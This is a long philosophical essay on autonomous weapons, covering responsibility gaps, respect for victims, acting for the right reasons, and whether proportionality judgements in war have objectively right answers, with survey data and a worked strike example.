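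The objection also assumes that an operator who is free to be merciful must also be free to be cruel, but engineers could partly separate the two freedoms. Most atrocities require the power to start an attack, while an operator can show mercy with only the power to stop one. Engineers could build a weapon that fires only if a machine finds the target lawful and a human agrees. Its operator could spare the bathing soldier but could not use the weapon to shoot a prisoner. Arkin has proposed something close to this, a "software safety" on a soldier's rifle that would assess the situation and act as an ethical adviser. He admits that a moment of doubt could get the soldier killed.

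Such a weapon would prevent unlawful killings only as reliably as the machine applied the law, and the decision to carry out a lawful killing would still depend on the operator's character. A soldier seeking revenge could not use it to murder prisoners, but he could still have used it to shoot the girl.

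## Must the moral agent be human?

Some of the reasons for keeping a human as moral agent depend on machines being poor judges. Suppose they were good ones. An enemy soldier in an empty field is firing a mortar at a village. In one version, an operator watches him through a drone's camera, sees that nobody else is near, and fires a missile to save the villagers. The missile kills him and the villagers survive. In the other version, an autonomous weapon analyses the same picture, selects the same man and fires the same missile at the same moment, with the same result.

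If an attack is wrong when a machine carries it out but not when a human does, better machines will not fix the problem. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains that some philosophers looked for an objection of this kind because they found the usual ones contingent, meaning that engineers might one day fix the faults. The main objections of this kind concern who answers for the killing, whether it respects the victim, and whether the killer acts for the right reasons.

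### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when the machine does it.

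1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes, above all the wrongful ones.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills wrongfully, there is nobody whom people can fairly hold responsible.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least we owe an enemy. He argues that if nobody answers for a man's death, we have treated him like vermin, and his relatives never learn who killed him or why. Sparrow grants that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame. He objects to weapons that by their nature typically do so, and thinks that anti-personnel mines share this fault.

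Sparrow reaches the second premise by elimination. The programmers may have warned buyers about the weapon's limits, and a machine that learns will make choices they could not predict or control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a better candidate, since we already blame officers when their artillery shells land off target. But shells do not choose targets, and the more freely a weapon chooses, the less the officer controls what it does. Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will. A machine that could suffer that way would be a person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would only replace one person's death with another's.

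Autonomous weapons can create a *responsibility gap*, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes his own decisions, so his commander does not fully control him, but he is too young to be blamed.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute the comparison with child soldiers. They argue that people who entrust a dangerous task to an agent not competent to do it become responsible for the outcome. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and people readily blame him for the killings those children committed. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone is likewise to blame if the learner crashes.

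For a weapon that passed every reasonable test, Simpson and Müller draw an analogy with engineering. Engineers build a bridge to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that society requires after weighing the cost of building it, its value, and who would suffer if it failed. The engineer, the inspector or the driver of an overweight lorry is at fault if the bridge collapses in conditions that it should have withstood, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years.

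Governments could regulate autonomous weapons as they do drugs, by setting an acceptable failure rate, testing and licensing the weapons, and penalising whoever falls short. Suppose that regulators accept hallucinations in one in 1,000 patients who take a malaria drug. They can tell whether the drug meets that standard only by counting cases across many patients, not from one man's hallucinations. The company is responsible for that man's hallucinations, because it knowingly sold a drug that would harm a few people, but it is not to blame if the drug meets the standard.

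Simpson and Müller admit that this leaves a "blameworthiness gap" for failures within the accepted rate. They think the moral question is whether a weapon spreads the risks of war fairly, and that Sparrow is wrong to make everything depend on blame. Suppose that in one campaign, human soldiers would carry out 30 wrongful attacks, each with a culprit, and autonomous weapons would carry out 10, all within the accepted rate and none with a culprit. Sparrow's first premise favours using the soldiers, even though they would carry out 20 more wrongful attacks. The example also overstates the soldiers' advantage, since in real wars there is rarely a culprit for each wrongful death. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, notes that nobody was personally accountable for the malfunction when a Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

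The tolerance level fits Sparrow's example less well. A regulator can accept that some missiles will go astray, but it would be strange to set an acceptable rate at which a weapon may massacre prisoners. Simpson and Müller could reply that a machine's attack on prisoners is an equipment failure with terrible results, because a machine has no malice. Whether that reply is good depends on whether the weapon is more like a soldier or a missile.

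Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, is sure that it is more like a missile. He thinks that ordinary views about blame in war already cover any weapon without moral understanding, because such a weapon is a tool and the people who authorised it to act are responsible. His main example, though, is a human soldier, Private First Class Steven Green. During a deployment to Iraq that began in 2005, Green and three other soldiers slipped away from their post, and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and on a medical form he gave his interests as "None other than killing Iraqis". Schieman also blames the leaders who kept him in the field. Commanders who use a weapon they should have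 known was indiscriminate would be at fault in the same way.

The example also helps Sparrow. Schieman says that Green's blame is more or less independent of his leaders'. If a machine had taken Green's place, his share of the blame would have disappeared, and his leaders' share would not have grown to replace it. Green's leaders also had ample warning, whereas Sparrow is asking about a commander who had none. Schieman can answer that a tool never had a share of blame, so none is missing. He fears that many of us may come to share the blame for killings that machines carry out on our behalf, because sophisticated weapons demand more foresight and competence from people.

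Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. A gap would be a case in which a machine did something for which blame is fitting, but no human is to blame for it. They argue that the supposed examples are of two ordinary kinds. Either the harm was an accident and there is no blame to assign, or someone is to blame indirectly, as a drunk is to blame for harm he could have prevented while sober. Likewise, an officer who could not have stopped the weapon in flight may still have been wrong to launch it.

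Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a *control gap*. An agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent can cause harm but lacks the moral control that it should have or at least imitate. They argue for a duty to close such gaps because the gaps put people at unacceptable risk. They propose four ways to do so: making the machine a true moral agent, giving people meaningful human control, engineering for safety, and social control.

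The proposal shifts attention from punishment to prevention, which can save more lives. Only one of the four remedies puts a human in charge of the weapon, so a safe enough machine might need no human moral agent. The proposal does less for the victim's family. They would learn that the death was an accident and that no blame is left unassigned, but Sparrow thinks they are owed a person who answers for it, and engineering cannot settle whether he is right.

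The most recent reply, *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, comes from inside the military and argues that any accountability gap results from what institutions choose or neglect to do. It holds that commanders may not ethically use a weapon unless they can reliably understand how it will behave in the setting where they use it. Sparrow thinks a weapon's unpredictability excuses the commander, but this paper treats it as the reason to blame him. It compares the commander to a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep.

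A navy can make a captain answer for something she neither did nor saw. But losing a command is a much lighter penalty than a war crime conviction, and few people would think it fair to jail her. A senior officer might agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow's first premise, as he words it, requires only that someone accept responsibility or be capable of bearing it, so such a promise would seem to satisfy it. It would also be less unfair to punish a volunteer, provided he could have refused and had real control over where the weapon went, since an operator who takes the blame for a fault he could not have prevented is only a scapegoat.

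### Respect

Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine "without morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of killing, even if it is more accurate than a person. He wanted a human to "decide afresh" every time.

1. It is permissible to kill a person only if someone recognises the worth of that person's life in deciding to end it.
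2. Only a human being can recognise this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no human has considered the person who is about to die.
4. The attack therefore wrongs the victim, even if he is a lawful target.

Human Rights Watch uses a version of this argument against autonomous weapons, saying that their algorithms reduce people to data points. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who defended a ban in 2012, argues that the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement.

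*Robots and Respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives the most careful version of the argument. Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that even enemies relate to each other as persons, so a soldier must direct his violence at his opponent as a person and not merely as an obstacle. A machine cannot take part in such a relationship. Sparrow thinks this case against autonomous weapons is weaker than many of its supporters believe, but strong enough to justify a prohibition. He also argues that if most people find it revolting to be killed by a robot, an army that uses robots to kill shows disrespect by ignoring that revulsion. This would justify a rule against such weapons today, but the revulsion may fade as people get used to them.

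Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, offers the strongest reply. He denies the third premise in one sense, arguing that autonomous weapons do not decide anything because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. When such a weapon kills, he argues, the people who chose the kinds of people and objects it would attack have decided to kill. He adds that even Sparrow admits this.

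His other objection is that human killing in war rarely offers the recognition that critics find missing from machines. He thinks these critics have a romantic and outdated picture of war, in which most killing happens face to face, and overestimate how much soldiers think about the consequences of killing. A gun crew firing at map coordinates recognises nobody, and neither did the bomber pilots over Kosovo. If killing people without recognising them wrongs them, then artillery and bombing have wronged people in this way for more than a century.

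In the mortar case, an operator who watched the man through a camera may have seen him as a person, and the autonomous weapon did not. But suppose the first attack had come from a gun crew ten kilometres away, who knew only that something in the field was firing at the village. Then neither attack would have involved recognising the man as a person, and respect would no longer explain why the machine's attack is worse.

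One could answer Heller by accepting that artillery is also disrespectful. This is consistent, but it makes the objection much less useful against autonomous weapons in particular. Jenkins and Purves (2016), replying to Sparrow, concluded that the supposed difference in respect between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

Sparrow's reply, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves, however they are used. He rejects the common explanation that these weapons are evil because they can never distinguish soldiers from civilians, since even anti-personnel mines can do that when an army fences and marks the minefield. In his first article, he had already argued that autonomous weapons are evil because of the disrespect they show for the enemy's humanity. That explains what kind of wrong their use would involve, but a defender of the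 argument still has to show that using artillery does not involve the same wrong.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to find a moral difference between autonomous weapons and artillery. They suggest that soldiers on both sides are parties to a kind of contract, under which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only by other human combatants. A commander cannot pass the resulting privilege to attack on to a machine, which does not understand the value of a life. On this view, the contract covers a gun crew that cannot see the people it fires at, but not an autonomous weapon.

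The proposal drops the claim that made the argument vulnerable to Heller, that the killer must consider each victim. But no soldier has ever agreed to such a contract, so its terms must be those soldiers would reasonably accept. They might well accept machines that kept their own side out of danger. The contract also does not cover civilians, who never gave up the right not to be attacked. The law permits attacks that kill some of them incidentally, whether a human or a machine fires.

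Some critics focus on the killer rather than the victim and argue that whoever takes a life must be able to suffer for it psychologically. Heller rejects this as well. Keeping a human in the attack so that someone will feel its weight can also harm that person. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) argues that people can become "enmeshed" with the machines they work with, in ways that may add to moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes to be wrong.

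Heller's wider argument is less secure. He lists the ways human judgement fails in combat, from cognitive biases and exhaustion to fear and anger, and concludes that it is only a matter of time before machines follow the law better than soldiers ever will. These failings are real, and the idealised soldier in many critiques does not exist, but this does not show that machines will judge well. His reply on respect does not depend on that forecast, because it relies only on how people already kill in war.

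### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that no set of rules can capture morality. The second would apply even if a machine always chose correctly.

1. Whoever decides to take a life should do it for the right reasons, as well as choosing the right target.
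2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. There is therefore something wrong with letting a machine decide to take a life, even when it chooses the right target.

For the first premise, they draw on the just-war tradition, which holds that a state needs a right intention when it goes to war, and argue that intentions also matter in the conduct of individual soldiers. For the second, they argue that acting for a reason involves an attitude, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of firing. A weapon can detect that a man is shelling a village, but it has no attitude towards the villagers, so their danger cannot be its reason for firing.

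They support this with two imagined soldiers. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war against its members so that he can kill them lawfully. The other is a sociopath who kills only legitimate targets but feels no moral concern. Both follow every rule, yet most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They concede that armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but argue that accepting a few is very different from a policy of deploying large numbers of them.

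Suppose the hater is sitting at the drone operator's screen. He sees the mortar, fires at the same moment and kills the same man, delighted to have an excuse. An officer would choose an equally skilled, conscientious operator over him, partly for the practical reason that the hater may commit a crime later. Even if we stipulate that he will never break a rule, the officer would probably still have some preference for the conscientious operator, which supports the first premise.

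But if he is the only operator on duty and the villagers will die unless he fires, hardly anyone would want him to hold back. His motive reflects badly on him, but it does not make the shot wrong. Likewise, the machine's lack of reasons may justify choosing a conscientious human when one is available, but not letting the mortar keep firing. At most, the right-reasons argument shows that a machine's correct attack is worse in one respect than a good soldier's.

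The best reply compares machines with soldiers as they are. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that it is better to send weapons that cannot act for wrong reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Preferring soldiers for their reasons makes sense only if we idealise them. Young's reply assumes that acting for a bad reason is much worse than acting for no reason. Someone who thought a machine's indifference was as bad as hatred would still prefer an army of mostly decent people. The mortar case supports Young, because the hater seems worse than the machine.

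Purves and colleagues accept some awkward results of their view. A conventional landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it. A smarter mine that could recognise soldiers and spare children would face an objection that does not apply to the conventional mine, because only the smarter mine would choose whom to kill. They add that its ability to spare civilians would still make it morally better in that respect. This answer is reasonable, but it shows that the objection may have little weight when lives are at stake.

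It is also unclear whose reasons count. If Heller is right that the weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, the reasons for the mortarman's death are those of the commander who launched it, who may have wanted to protect villages from attack. Purves and colleagues reply that such a weapon is not inert, since its purpose is to discriminate between targets on its own. Even so, the commander's reason differs little from the operator's here. The operator killed the mortarman because he was shelling the village, and the commander's general instruction covered the mortarman for exactly that reason.

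*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, makes a similar objection to both Sparrow and Purves and colleagues. It argues that they incoherently treat the weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. On the paper's view, if the machine truly decides, we can judge its conduct, and if it does not, we should judge the people behind it. Child soldiers are a counterexample, because children make real decisions before they can bear full responsibility for them. But the objection is stronger if machines are unlike children, and it is hard to see how a weapon with no beliefs or wishes of its own would resemble them.

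The responsibility and right-reasons arguments are difficult to use together. Sparrow assumes that the weapon will act on something like its own beliefs and values, which in his view breaks the link to the commander. Purves and colleagues argue that it cannot act on reasons. If they are right, the weapon looks more like a tool, and the case for holding the commander responsible becomes stronger.

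### A ban, a human in the chain, or a human at the moment of attack

Even if all three arguments were sound, they would support different rules.

| Argument | What it would support if sound |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | People somewhere in the chain who can foresee and limit what the weapon does, and a ban on weapons for which nobody can |
| Respect, as Heyns puts it | A human decision about each use of force, at the time |
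| Right reasons | A preference for a conscientious human at the moment of attack, which enough saved lives could outweigh |

Only the respect argument requires a human at the moment of every attack. Having a human approve each shot would not fully solve Sparrow's problem of responsibility. He accepted in 2007 that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected militaries to drop the requirement as combat sped up. He also pointed out that a fighter pilot may decide to fire based on computer-generated icons that mark each aircraft as friend or enemy. If the icons are wrong, it is again unclear whether the pilot is to blame. But if a commander understood the weapon well and confined it to a place where he could predict its behavior, he could answer for its attacks without approving each one.

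The right-reasons argument is the easiest to overstate. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, describes it as an argument that deploying such weapons is impermissible. But Purves and colleagues say they are not defending an absolute prohibition, and that their objection could give way if the weapons were significantly better morally than human soldiers. Putting a human in the loop would not always meet the objection either. An operator who approves a strike because the machine recommended it, or because he has 50 more to review, has not killed for the reason that makes the killing right.

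Leveringhaus's point about revising the decision to kill also favours having a human at the moment of attack, and it does not depend on a theory of respect or reasons. Some critics add that a commander who has nobody there abdicates his responsibility. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2017) discusses this argument in a paper on fire-and-forget weapons, but he does not think that autonomous weapons raise a deep moral problem. He compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into court. In each case we hand a task to an agent we do not directly control, and law and morality already regulate such arrangements. He recognises that the comparison works only if the robot is competent. The last chance to reconsider also matters a great deal for a weapon that searches for hours after launch, but hardly at all for a bullet.

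To justify a ban, one must also show that the wrong in question outweighs whatever good the weapons would do. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing them, and opposes a ban for now. If a machine chose as well as a good soldier, Arkin's argument about fear and revenge would count in its favour, because a force of such machines would make fewer wrongful attacks than an army of real soldiers.

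## Do moral questions in war have objectively right answers?

The arguments for a human moral agent mostly assume that moral questions in war have right answers. They assume, for example, that shooting the girl with the goats would have been wrong, and that some number of civilian deaths is too many for a given target. People who doubt that this favours humans may be making either of two claims, which are easily confused.

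*Claim A* is that moral questions in war have no objectively right answers, meaning answers that hold whatever people think. *Claim B* is that they may have such answers, but a machine could in principle reach any of them.

Claim A and claim B would each undermine the idea that humans should decide because only they can find the right answer, but the two claims need different evidence. A machine that reliably judged well would support claim B. Someone who accepts claim A cannot cite such a machine as evidence, because under that claim "judged well" means only that the machine's verdicts matched somebody's values.

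Few writers on weapons say outright that moral questions in war always have objectively right answers, or that they never do. Scharre wrote that many decisions in war have no objectively right answer, but he was sure that shooting the girl would have been wrong. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, comes close to both positions. He thinks that a legal question arguably has several plausible readings and no uniquely right one, and he suggests that morality may be partly "made up as we go along", so that on some points there is nothing yet to know. But he also writes that people are discovering moral truths, and that programmers could give a machine rules for finding the right moral rules. His views are consistent only if some moral questions have right answers and others do not.

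### Five views of one strike

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel 2019), a research report in Hebrew, describes a strike that makes a useful test case. One country has unjustly invaded another to annex part of its territory. After two weeks and heavy losses, the defenders have slowed the invaders but not driven them out. They can now bomb the enemy's general staff headquarters, next to a densely populated area. Their army estimates that the strike would kill about 30 civilians. There is no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow.

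Suppose an officer says that a strike would be disproportionate. Philosophers disagree about what kind of statement she has made and what could make it true. These questions are the subject of metaethics.

A *moral realist* thinks there is a fact about whether 30 deaths are too many for an attack on a headquarters. An officer's answer can be wrong even if her whole army agrees with it. Realists can accept that nobody knows the right answer.

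An *error theorist*, such as J. L. Mackie in his 1977 book *Ethics*, agrees that she is trying to state a fact but thinks her claim is false because there are no moral facts. On this view, her colleague's claim that the strike is morally justified is also false. Error theorists can still oppose the strike, for instance because they care about the people who live nearby.

*Expressivists* think she is voicing disapproval, or commitment to a rule against such strikes, rather than describing anything. On this view, she and her colleague disagree as two people might about where to go on holiday, though with far more at stake. Some expressivists, notably Simon Blackburn, think it still makes sense to call her judgement true, and to say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it.

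For a *relativist* such as Gilbert Harman, her statement can be true only relative to some group's moral framework. If her army's framework is stricter than an ally's, she can be right to call the strike disproportionate while the ally's officer is right to call it proportionate.

A *constructivist* thinks the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce. One such procedure is to ask which rule people would accept if they did not know whether they would live beside the headquarters or in the invaded country. John Rawls used this kind of choice to derive principles of justice. The answer would depend on how people reason, but not on what this officer or her army thinks. Some constructivists expect all rational people to reach the same answer, while others think it depends on the values each person starts with.

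Error theory, relativism and simpler forms of expressivism support the claim that moral questions in war have no objectively right answers. Realism contradicts it, and constructivism may support or contradict it. But none of these theories is about war in particular. Anyone who relies on Mackie's error theory to support the claim has to say the same of every moral question, including whether it is wrong to rob a neighbour or to waste lives that a better weapon would save. Most people who doubt that moral questions in war have right answers presumably mean something narrower, and for that they need reasons specific to war.

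### Lives and military advantage

The most obvious reason is that proportionality requires a commander to compare two things that nobody measures in the same units. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an article about the research, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the missing step as a coefficient. In symbols, the rule would be

*N* = *k* × *V*

where *V* is the military value of the target, *N* is the largest number of civilians whom the attack may kill, and *k* converts one into the other. He calls military value "a matter of subjective judgment" and says that nobody can say what the coefficient should be. He comes close to claim A here, but only about this one calculation.

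Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* when no common unit measures both. People can often still compare such values. They don't need an exact conversion rate to see that destroying a headquarters is worth a broken window, or that destroying one lorry is not worth a thousand lives. The lack of a common unit matters only when the comparison is close.

An argument associated with the philosopher Joseph Raz suggests that some close comparisons have no answer. Suppose the officer thinks hard and cannot say whether attacking, with 30 expected deaths, is better or worse than holding back. If the two options were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make that option better, so she should clearly attack if the estimate fell to 29. But most people in her position would be as unsure at 29 as they were at 30. The options are therefore not equal, and neither seems better.

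This is a good argument against an exact exchange rate between lives and military advantage, but a weaker one for claim A, because the officer would feel the same if one option really were better and she could not tell which. A realist can say that a limit exists but the officer does not know where it is.

Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor responding to Statman's team, suggests supplying the missing unit by translating the military advantage, wherever possible, into the lives that an attack would save on both sides. He also suggests reversing the case and asking how many of our own civilians we would accept as a justified loss if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage by attacking us. The reversal is a good check on partiality and resembles the constructivist's procedure, but somebody still has to judge how many of their own people would be an acceptable loss.

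### When every option is wrong

A different reason for doubt is that war can leave people with no right thing to do. Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), written during the Vietnam War, describes two kinds of moral thinking. Utilitarian thinking is concerned with what will happen and requires us to bring about the least harm. Absolutist thinking is concerned with what we do to people and forbids some acts, such as deliberately killing the harmless, even when they would prevent more deaths. Nagel found both compelling. If a massacre were the only way to prevent a much greater evil, he thought, a person might do wrong whether they committed it or let the evil happen. He thought it naive to suppose that every moral problem has a solution.

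This point is different from claim A. A chess player can be in a position where every legal move loses, and that is a fact about the position even if both players miss it. In the same way, "every course open to this commander is wrong" is an answer, and it may be the correct one. Nagel later defended the objectivity of moral reasons, and in "The Fragmentation of Value" (1977) he argued that a decision between values with no common scale can be correct even if nobody can fully explain why.

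Bernard Williams gave a better argument from dilemmas to something like claim A in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). When two of our factual beliefs conflict and we learn that one is true, we drop the other. But when we act on one of two conflicting obligations, the other remains and leaves regret, much as a frustrated desire does. Williams thought this made moral judgements look less like beliefs about how things are. Philippa Foot replied in 1983 that "ought" can mean either that someone has an obligation or that an act is the best one, all things considered. Two conflicting obligations can both be real, just as a man can owe money to two people when he can pay only one. So he can regret the unpaid debt even if there is a fact about whom he should have paid.

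Nagel's dilemmas pose a problem for realists who accept them. If the commander ought to refuse the massacre and ought to prevent the greater evil, it seems to follow that he ought to do both. He cannot do both, and people usually think that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Realists have to deny that the two obligations combine, accept that people can be obliged to do the impossible, or say that one course is less wrong and that Nagel has described how terrible it would still be. They can do any of these and still hold that moral questions have objective answers.

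Michael Walzer took up Nagel's problem in "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973). In his example, a newly elected politician learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, due to go off within 24 hours. A captured rebel leader may know where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought the politician might be right to give the order but would still be guilty of a wrong, and that a good politician would feel that guilt. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer applied similar reasoning to a "supreme emergency", such as Britain's position early in the Second World War. He thought bombing German cities might have been defensible then, although it meant killing innocent people.

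Dirty hands are easier to explain if moral questions have objectively right answers. A leader's guilt over dirty hands is appropriate only if he has done something wrong, and if there are no right answers, it cannot be a fact that he has. An expressivist could still explain why he feels guilty and why we admire him for it, so the example is compatible with realism but does not prove it.

Neither case is much like the strike on the headquarters. Nagel and Walzer were mainly worried about people who deliberately do something terrible to prevent something worse. The pilots who bomb the headquarters would not be trying to kill the neighbours, and Nagel's absolutist does not forbid every death caused as a side effect. A proportionality decision is hard because it requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, so it is more useful here to know how people weigh them.

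### What the experts answered

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) published the experiment for which they had written the headquarters case. They surveyed 289 academics who had published on the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 Americans chosen to resemble the general public. Everyone read about the headquarters and about a small air base, one of three the enemy was using. Participants who thought a target was legitimate then chose one of four answers: the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, it was permissible even if it killed almost any number of civilians, it was permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they wrote down, or they could not give a reasoned answer.

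The academics and officers mostly avoided the two extreme answers, whereas the public spread itself fairly evenly over the extremes and the numerical option. Statman and colleagues report these figures for the people who wrote down a number:

| Largest acceptable number of civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
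| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. A few enormous answers raised the academics' average to 2,027, although their median was 125. The team counted a group as reasonably consistent if the range of its middle half was no larger than its median. No group of experts, American or not, met this standard. For the headquarters, the academics from outside the United States came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median. The American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times.

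The experts' answers were not random. Academics and officers who gave numbers for both targets allowed more deaths, on average, for the headquarters than for the less important air base. In an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings, and their judgements also responded to the facts that ought to matter. The officers showed no sign of the biases tested for. The academics' numbers showed some sign of depending on which target they read about first, but an effect that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

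The figures call for some caution because, by the team's count, only 82 of the 289 academics gave a number for at least one target. The rest chose another answer, gave none or had already rejected the targets, so we do not know what limits they would have set. The 66 who gave a number for the headquarters may be unusual in thinking that such a limit can be expressed as a number.

Disagreement on this scale is a problem for anyone who wants experts to tell a commander where the limit lies. It does not establish claim A, nor does the team say so. They write that no empirical test can show whether a value judgement is true, so they tested reliability instead. They treat agreement as necessary for reliability but not sufficient, since experts can agree on a mistake. In a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, members of the team again question whether experts can give practical guidance,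 and propose approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides.

Disagreement does not prove claim A, because people can disagree about a question that has an answer, as NASA's engineers and managers did about the risk of losing a shuttle. The participants may also have disagreed more about the war than about morality. They were told that destroying the headquarters would have considerable strategic value, but not how many lives it would save. Suppose two professors agree that an army may kill one enemy civilian, as a side effect, for every four lives a strike saves. If the first guesses that this strike would save 200 lives and the second guesses 2,000, the first allows 50 deaths and the second allows 500. Their values are identical, but their limits are as far apart as the two ends of the middle half of the academics' answers.

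This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Kremnitzer suggests that the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the rule, different estimates of the military advantage, and conflicting moral intuitions, which range from opposing any incidental killing of civilians to accepting any number of deaths if the gain is large enough. Only the conflict of intuitions is a moral disagreement of the kind that claim A requires, and the experiment cannot show how much of the overall disagreement it explains.

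The best evidence for claim A in the experiment is who disagreed with whom. Answers differed by nationality, while the academics' field and the officers' combat experience made no real difference. Americans gave higher and more scattered numbers than the others, and Israel Democracy Institute researchers highlighted that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. Mackie argued that moral disagreement between societies is easier to explain if people's moral views come from their way of life than if they are perceiving moral facts, some of them badly. The experiment looks like a small example of this. A realist can reply that one of the two military cultures has distorted its officers' judgement, but the reply would be stronger if the realist could say which one and how we could tell.

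The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in "Objectivity and Truth" (1996) that being unsure of the answer to a question does not entitle someone to say it has no right answer. That is a further claim and needs its own argument. By this standard, the experiment gives us good reason to be uncertain about the limit for the headquarters. The argument about 29 and 30 deaths is a better reason to think there may be no exact limit.

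### The strike in numbers

Claim A is easier to judge if we separate the parts of a proportionality decision. Here is the headquarters strike again, with invented details that keep the original total of 30 deaths.

Some parts of a moral question in war are matters of fact, such as whether the general staff is in the building, how many people are at home in the block next door, and whether the enemy's air defences will have recovered by tomorrow. An officer may not know the answers, but they do not depend on her values.

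Other parts are estimates. Suppose the planners think there is a 50% chance that the bombs will hit only the headquarters and kill 10 civilians, a 40% chance that they will damage the block next door and kill 35, and a 10% chance that the block will collapse and kill 110. The expected number of deaths is

0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.1 × 110 = 30

They also think the strike has an 80% chance of disrupting the enemy's command, and that success would shorten the war enough to save 20 of their own civilians and 80 of their own soldiers. So they expect the strike to save 16 civilians and 64 soldiers on average. Some estimates are better founded than others, and people can check some of them against the results of many strikes. The number of lives a strike saves is harder to check, because nobody sees how the war would have gone without it.

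The rest are value judgments. To compare 30 civilian deaths with saving 16 civilians and 64 soldiers, the officer has to decide how much the life of one of her own soldiers counts relative to that of an enemy civilian. Soldiers accept risks that civilians do not, and some philosophers think soldiers must take on extra danger to spare civilians. The table shows the total benefit, measured in civilian lives, for three possible weights. The last column assumes that the strike saves only half as many people as the planners predicted.

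| Weight of a soldier's life against a civilian's | Benefit if the estimate is right | Benefit if the strike saves half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |

If the benefit only has to match the 30 deaths, the strike is acceptable in three of the six cases. Two officers who trust the same estimate can reach opposite verdicts if one gives soldiers a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.2. They can also disagree when both use 0.5, if only one of them trusts the planners.

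She also has to decide how large the benefit must be relative to the harm. The legal test is whether the harm would be excessive, which seems to allow harm somewhat greater than the benefit. Kremnitzer would reverse the burden and allow an attack only if the advantage is significantly more important than the harm. If "significantly" means twice as important, the strike is acceptable in only one of the six cases, the one where a soldier's life counts as much as a civilian's and the planners are right.

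The law does not set these values. Aaron O'Connell, a retired Marine colonel, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that the test is what a reasonable person would accept, and that this hypothetical person has to decide whether 20, 200 or 2,000 deaths are too many. He called it "a pretty loose standard". The same report quotes a description of approval by rank, in which a major decides when an attack may kill 10 people, a colonel when it may kill 100 and a general when it may kill 1,000. Such a procedure gives the graver decisions to more senior officers, but it does not give them a formula for deciding.

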